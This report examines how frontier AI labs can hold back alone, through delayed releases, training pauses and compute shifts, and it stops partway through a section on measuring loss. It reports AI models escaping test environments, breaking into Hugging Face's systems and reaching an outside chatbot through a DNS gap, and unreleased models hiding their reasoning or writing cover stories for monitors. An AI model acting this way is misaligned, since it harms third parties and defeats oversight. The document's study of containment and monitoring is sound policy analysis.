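# What a frontier AI lab can hold back on its own

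## What a lab can hold back, and what counts as acting alone

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 senior people at several of these companies said publicly that AI might soon improve too fast for anyone to control, and most of them looked to governments for a way to slow the whole field at once. But a lab can also hold back a model, a training run, some of its computing power, a dangerous skill or a research paper, or turn away a customer, without anyone else's agreement. People disagree about whether holding back alone does any good, partly because they mean different things by it.

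### From training to sale

A lab starts with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for doing them well. The third is internal deployment, when the lab's own staff and software agents begin to use the model, often before any outsider can. Finally, the lab releases the model to the general public or to selected customers.

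Internal deployment matters more than it used to because models now help to build their successors. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's model, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Here, recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that designs its successor with full autonomy, but the broader sense is more useful here because a lab can hold back by degrees. A lab that keeps a model from the public while its own researchers use it at full speed has slowed its sales but may not have slowed anything else.

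Every stage uses compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A lab can spend it on serving customers, on safety research, or on capability research, which aims to make models stronger and includes the big training runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is based on this split. In its worked example, companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capabilities. The group also expects most research to mix safety and capability work. If that is right, when a lab reports moving compute from one to the other, outsiders have to trust how it classifies the work.

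Besides familiar options such as releasing a model late, a lab has some newer ones. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects that included alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also described a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones.

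| Option | What the lab does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Later or narrower release | Sells a finished model late, or only to selected customers | Release |
| Later training | Puts off the start of a training run | Pretraining or reinforcement learning |
| Later research use | Keeps a new model out of its own research for a set time | Internal deployment |
| Less capability research | Moves compute or staff to safety work or to customers | Compute and staff time, at every stage |
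| Omitted capabilities | Leaves dangerous knowledge or skills out of a model | Pretraining data, reinforcement learning tasks |
| Refused customers and uses | Turns down a buyer or a kind of work | Release and the service that follows |
| Less publication | Keeps methods and results to itself | Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to rivals |

### The definition and its neighbours

Unilateral restraint means a lab choosing to do less than it otherwise would, without requiring rivals to do the same. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes two forms of a closely related idea, "individual capability restraint". (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity.) A lab that is "burning a lead" is far enough ahead to slow down and spend the time on safety without falling behind. A lab that is "dropping out of the race" slows or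 stops even though it will fall behind. Burning a lead gives a lab only as much time as the lead contains, which may not be much if everyone is racing. Dropping out leaves the remaining racers free to create the same danger. People often mistakenly raise objections to dropping out against a lab that proposes only to burn part of its lead.

Coordinated pacing is different because several labs slow down together, by agreement or under common rules. Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a named activity, such as training or release. A lab can do either alone or with others.

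When a government orders a halt, the lab no longer chooses whether to stop. The bluntest measure on the AI Futures Project's list would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A lab that did so would be complying with the law, whatever it thought of the policy.

An ordinary safeguard makes a product safe enough to sell. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. The classifiers count as a safeguard because they let Anthropic sell the model more widely than it otherwise would have. Keeping Mythos 5 from most customers was restraint. The distinction can blur, because a safeguard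 may also require a company to give up harmless business. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to be surer of catching harmful ones.

A commercial delay that a lab describes as caution is the hardest case to rule out, because from outside it can look exactly like restraint. When Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the compute on later stages as part of its normal cycle. Another commenter thought an employee would blow the whistle on a sham. Neither offered evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence an outsider could have. The relevant evidence would be the training schedule from before anyone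 decided on the delay.

### Four test cases

**A pause after an accident.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The models reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

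OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and barred its researchers from using it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Shutting off a model that had just attacked another company is an ordinary safeguard. Pausing other training goes further, and counts as unilateral restraint to the extent that it lasted longer than the repair required. Such a pause is still the lab's choice even if its written policy requires it, because the lab wrote the policy and can change it. But a pause after a breach is weak evidence that the lab would slow down when nothing has gone wrong.

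**The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.** Three days after the two models came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, points out that this went further than the order, since Anthropic did not try to separate foreign nationals from other customers.

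Strictly, then, American customers lost access through Anthropic's decision, which makes the case borderline. It still falls outside the definition because the company cut everyone off to comply with the directive and would otherwise have kept selling the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a commercial model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

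A delay caused by a chip shortage is not restraint. If a lab plans a release for March but manages it only in June because its hardware arrived late, rivals gain three months, just as they would if the lab had held the model back on purpose. Whether the lab showed restraint depends on what it would have done with the chips in hand. If a shortage would have delayed the release by three months anyway and the lab waits five, citing safety, only the last two months can count as restraint.

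A promise to stop if others do doesn't count as acting alone, because nothing changes until rivals act. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that Anthropic expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This may have some value as an offer to coordinate. Carlsmith compares some versions of the race to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too, so a credible signal of willingness makes cooperation more likely. A lab that stopped for three months and then invited others to join would count as acting alone, because it would have stopped without waiting for them.

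### How the question became pressing

The early public argument was about labs coordinating to stop at once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who had organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted because they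 were in a "race to the bottom".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given another reason for thinking that 2023 was too early for a pause. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people very effectively, so a lab that stopped would have had little to study. On this view, the value of a pause depends on what people can do with the time, and by 2026 they could do much more.

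In their June 2026 essay, Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause on its own immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" and would not create the wider deliberation they thought was missing. They did not estimate how soon another lab would take the lead. Their claim is plausible for a leader that stops and stays stopped. It applies much less to a delay shorter than the leader's lead, or to measures such as refusing a customer, which need not slow research at all.

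On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Thezvi also reprinted an early count which, using LinkedIn staff figures, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories have experienced the competitive pressure themselves, so their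 statement is good evidence that it exists, but they offered no evidence about whether a lab that resisted it would achieve anything.

In September, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic committed to taking only one of the plan's three steps alone, which was to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. The other two steps required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Hosting evaluators makes a later promise to slow down easier to believe, but does not itself slow development. Anthropic's own delay came in November. Even then, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,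 Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay on other grounds. He asked why the industry should police itself at all when the man proposing the plan ran the company that was winning the race. The objection is stronger against restraint by a single lab, because that lab chooses what to hold back and when to resume.

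### What to ask of each option

Most objections to acting alone rest on how rivals would respond, so their response comes first. Rivals may slow down too, carry on as before or speed up. Much depends on how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped (catch-up time) and how much followers rely on copying the leader.

A lab that holds back may lose revenue, as well as researchers who want to work on the strongest models. But pressing ahead can also drive researchers away. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI.

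Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens when someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. Delaying a model's release may spare the public some months of risk from misuse without delaying the next, stronger model.

Finally, some kinds of restraint are easier for outsiders to check than others. Customers can see that a model is not on sale. Favaro and Clark consider a training run far easier to hide than a missile silo. An outsider needs access to a lab's internal records to learn whether the lab's own agents are already using an unreleased model.

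## Releasing models later or to fewer people

Labs have been holding back finished models since at least 2019. The model already exists in these cases, and the lab is deciding only who may use it and when. People tend to call all of this "not releasing" a model, but it covers four separate acts:

- *Delaying a launch.* The lab picks a later date, and on that date everyone gets the model.
- *Releasing in stages.* The lab puts out weaker versions first, or lets in larger and larger groups, and looks at what happens before it goes further.
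- *Releasing only to vetted users.* The lab checks who the users are and what they want the model for. It promises nothing to anyone else.
- *Withholding the model altogether.* Nobody outside the lab can use it, though the lab's own staff and software agents may.

All four reduce misuse while they last, because most would-be attackers can't use a model the lab won't give them access to. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can still use it. Releasing in stages also lets the lab learn from how people use a weak version before it releases a strong one.

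How holding back a model affects rivals depends on whether the lab publicizes it. A launch takes customers from other labs and shows those labs what is achievable, so they may hurry to respond. Delaying the launch without announcing the model postpones that pressure. If the lab announces a powerful model but gives it only to vetted users, rivals still learn immediately what is possible, though they keep more of their customers.

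None of these acts slows capability growth inside the lab. Staff can keep using the withheld model, and chips that would have served customers may become free for training. Accidents inside the lab also remain just as likely. For example, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in had never been on sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

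### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in a post called *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (or weights) and could continue a short prompt in fluent English. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

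On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own model the size of the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI wrote that month that it had spoken to more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had made their work easier by describing its method publicly. The company held back the full model for almost nine months, but the public had an equivalent after a little over six.

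OpenAI used the delay to study, with outside researchers, how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably wasn't the reason, since anyone could have downloaded the Brown model from late August. More likely, GPT-2 was less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared. The company had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It wanted researchers to get used to thinking about release before they had a dangerous model. It had some success, as the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took a similar approach with Grover, their own generator of fake news.

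Anthropic held back the first Claude mainly because it did not want to speed up other labs' work by showing what such a model could do. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, reasoning that it was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had.

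Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold Claude back delayed the commercial race over chatbots by at most about half a year, the time between Claude's training and ChatGPT's launch. Even that delay is uncertain, because Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The 2022 decision fits that description, since it let OpenAI reach consumers first.

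### Claude Mythos Preview

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available, because it judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

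Eleven outside organisations joined Glasswing at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also let in more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable model. Some independent developers accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

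According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to have them within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, scored 48.6%.

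When AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April, Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use that model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), also links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. On this evidence, the head start was about three weeks.

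But those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that many of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. This hid how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). Ten attempts is a small sample, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, but these findings suggest that three weeks is too pessimistic.

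Anthropic chose to end the public's wait in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. The model's safeguards hand risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that had. It had also written that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge, and at launch it settled for less precision.

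Attackers who wanted these skills without the safeguards had to wait longer. Their best option was an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The institute warned that this gap did not predict how soon they would match Mythos Preview's jump.

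In tests described by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step attack on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive work, and that Moonshot had since released the weights.

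Then, on 30 September, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had reached that level and had weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reasons to stress the danger. However, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a roughly similar lag using Epoch AI's own index.

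The length of the head start depends on whom the restriction was meant to stop. Ordinary customers could use a similar model with safeguards after three to nine weeks. An attacker who needed a model without effective safeguards had to wait almost six months, unless they could bypass the safeguards on public models. The longer delay seems more relevant for a policy meant to prevent hacking.

By early June, Glasswing's partners had used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and attackers can still exploit unpatched flaws. Disclosure can also help attackers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw, so anyone slow to install a fix would be exposed almost at once.

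The programme was also small compared with the problem. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, but estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands would probably need access to the best tools. However, it had chosen partners whose code many others rely on, and a fix in such code can protect many organisations that never had access to the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Whether the programme did enough depends on how many fixes reached the machines that needed them before September, which can't be worked out from the number of flaws found.

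The US government also influenced the later decisions. The White House had urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios, and Anthropic consulted the government before it expanded the programme in June. An executive order has since offered labs a standard way to delay a release. They can give federal agencies confidential access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) discusses the order. The scheme is voluntary, so the delay is still the lab's choice.

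Anthropic has kept vetted access in place after the emergency it was created for. The company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a series of later Mythos models, with access still limited to vetted organisations. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider, three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join.

### Anthropic's hold on general release

By late November, Anthropic was holding back new models from general release, even with safeguards attached. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches and would last until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models.

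Some news reports confused the hold on release with the delay to pretraining that Amodei announced in the same essay. Johnson wrote that the release delay would last six weeks. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a pause in release, though the article said that Anthropic had pushed back training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the hold on release without mentioning six weeks. The six-week delay applies to a training run that has not started, while the hold on release covers models that would otherwise be going on sale and depends on the classifiers rather than on a date.

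Tying a release to a condition rather than a fixed date has some merit, because a lab that has promised a date may feel bound to launch whether or not the safeguards work. But Anthropic itself decides when its classifiers are good enough, which weakens the condition. In June it wrote that it had yet to develop adequate safeguards, and a week later it was selling Fable 5.

It is too early to tell what the hold has achieved or which other lab will offer a comparable model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that's right and the hold lasts into the spring, customers will probably be able to buy an equally strong model elsewhere, perhaps with weaker classifiers. Anthropic would have avoided contributing to misuse, which matters, but the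 public would face much the same risk. The result would be better if other labs raised their standards in response, as Amodei hopes when he writes of "showing by example that responsible practices are possible".

### What the public cannot see

A week before Amodei's essay, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

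These accounts were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. But there is public evidence for the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Withholding a model may be less cautious than it sounds, mainly because outsiders can't see what the lab has. Suppose a lab keeps each new model inside for six months before selling it. Legislators, customers and most outside researchers judge AI by what they can try, so their picture of it is always six months old. Meanwhile, the lab's own researchers are using the stronger model to build its successor. If progress is speeding up, the same six-month delay means a larger gap in ability each year, and a small number of people decide how to use the stronger model. Rivals have to guess what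 the lab has, a situation the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled.

Supporters of withholding a model argue that it gives people who need to prepare more time. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get the same abilities. The argument is sound only if defenders get the model, or at least learn enough about it to know what to prepare for.

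Glasswing did fairly well on this count. Its partners used the model, AISI tested it, and Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling. A lab can evidently keep a model off the market without keeping its abilities secret. The objection is much stronger against a lab that says nothing and keeps using the model.

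Delaying a release also helps more against some dangers than others. A bank can use the time to patch its servers before a hacking model goes on sale, but it can do much less about a model that escapes from its developer's test environment, which can happen long before launch. The danger of such an escape comes during internal use, and a later release may mean more months of it. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this point. Besides the hold on sales, Amodei wrote that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

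Some people in the debate that Mills described would instead keep the strongest models inside the labs permanently, giving outsiders access only through products for particular fields such as science and mathematics. That would keep the models' skills from most attackers until an open-weight model caught up. By AISI's figures, that lag has been shrinking. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months, and those AISI tested in 2026 trailed by four to seven.

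## Delaying training runs and the research use of new models

A lab can still build on a model it doesn't sell, so to slow its own progress it has to stop or delay some of its development work. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training that was already under way. Anthropic has postponed the start of a training run and promised to wait after finishing a new model before using it for capability research.

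A six-week delay to a training run doesn't necessarily put a lab six weeks behind. A run needs chips and a recipe, which consists of the data, the model's design and the training method. Researchers can usually keep improving the recipe with small experiments while the big run waits. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that labs want to be sure of their methods before they commit to a long and costly pretraining run. The article also describes how xAI may have gone ahead with a large run without the best methods. The company pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some people blamed the recipe.

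A postponed training run can start with a better recipe, which lets the lab recover some of the lost time. The delay reduces the lab's progress only to the extent that its models remain weaker than they would have been without it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the stored-up improvements an "overhang". When a lab lifts its limit, it can use them quickly and may return close to its old trend. Before then, someone could leak or steal them. The three forecasters, from the AI Futures Project, think a temporary slowdown is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. This seems right. If a lab needs a month to secure its servers before it trains a dangerous model, the month is useful even if the lab later catches up completely.

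### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Early in August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* repeated Axios' suggestion that no frontier lab had slowed a model for this reason before. In the previous three weeks, agents in OpenAI's evaluations had escaped from their test environments at least three times, including in the break-in at Hugging Face.

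OpenAI gave details on 18 August in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* added that many other workloads were waiting to move to the improved environments, with safety and alignment work going first.

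The new monitoring inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. SmarterX estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it watches. If OpenAI has to fit both into a fixed compute budget, it can run those models about a sixth less. Over a year, that is a loss of about two months of activity, so the monitoring could slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The effect would be smaller if the company bought more chips.

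A month later, on 20 September, another model got out of a restricted training environment. The internal research model was working on a question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

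The alert beat the target OpenAI had set in August, so detection seems to have worked. But the environment still leaked, and the alert did not stop the run.

This time OpenAI paused training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Before restarting, it planned to validate its fixes and finish more tests in which people or models deliberately attack the system. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with improvements to alignment.

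During the pause, OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company was not convinced that the model would stay within its instructions. This was a separate decision, because a pause in training would not have stopped the release of a finished model.

By 18 November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to keep testing its containment. It had also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that jobs now stop automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. These measures fairly directly address what went wrong in September. But OpenAI described them seven weeks after training restarted, so some may have been added after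 the restart.

The two pauses with known dates total 25 days. Some of the progress OpenAI missed in August probably shifted to smaller training runs, which continued. Less work could continue in September, when the company also stopped evaluations and tool use. OpenAI also lost the compute it had spent on the escaped model when it abandoned that run, although its researchers kept what they had learned. The hold on the largest reinforcement learning run could have set OpenAI back more than all of these losses combined, depending on how long it lasted and how much the smaller runs made up for it.

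### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. He also said that no specific incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a lab will slow down when nothing has gone wrong.

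Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are so close together, but he qualified this in his footnotes. As Rojas noted, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If "far from all" means less than half, the net delay will be between three and six weeks. Only Anthropic can estimate it properly, because it depends on how quickly the company's small experiments are improving its training recipe.

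The postponement also covers only pretraining. Anthropic can still use more reinforcement learning to improve models it has already pretrained, though it has moved some of the people who do that work to safety projects. The company's own figures on earlier models show that the gains can be large.

### What would trigger a stop

An accident, the simplest kind of trigger, led to OpenAI's September pause. A lab can usually recognise an accident if its monitoring works, but only after the model has done something nobody intended. The escaped model did little damage in September when it contacted a chatbot, but the July break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious.

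A capability threshold should take effect sooner. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two levels. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reached "Critical" also required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down because of preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. But the framework leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its rules.

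While training was paused in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter default, under which labs would need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. A lab following this rule would stop whenever it couldn't make that argument, even without an accident or an alarming test result. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

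A lab could also promise to stop if its progress became too fast, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that such a promise would be hard to apply. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company called a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used one indicator in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

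If Anthropic had promised to stop at exactly two, the decision would have depended on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. A lab under commercial pressure could easily settle on an estimate of 1.97. It would do better to pick a quantity it can measure precisely. The two main candidates are the size of a training run and how well the resulting model predicts text.

### Counting operations

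Before a training run starts, a lab can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will need, which makes the count a convenient limit. American lawmakers have used 10^26 operations to identify the largest models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. In March 2025, Willison (2025) had recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. Evidently the company found ways to make much stronger models without exceeding 10^26 operations very often.

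A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A lower cap would have stopped some of them, but it would need to keep falling as methods improved. If a better training method halves the operations needed for a given result, a lab can match last year's model with half the compute, or train a better one without exceeding the old cap. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) made the same point about the acceleration of AI research, much of which seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

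### Measuring loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on through N tokens, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

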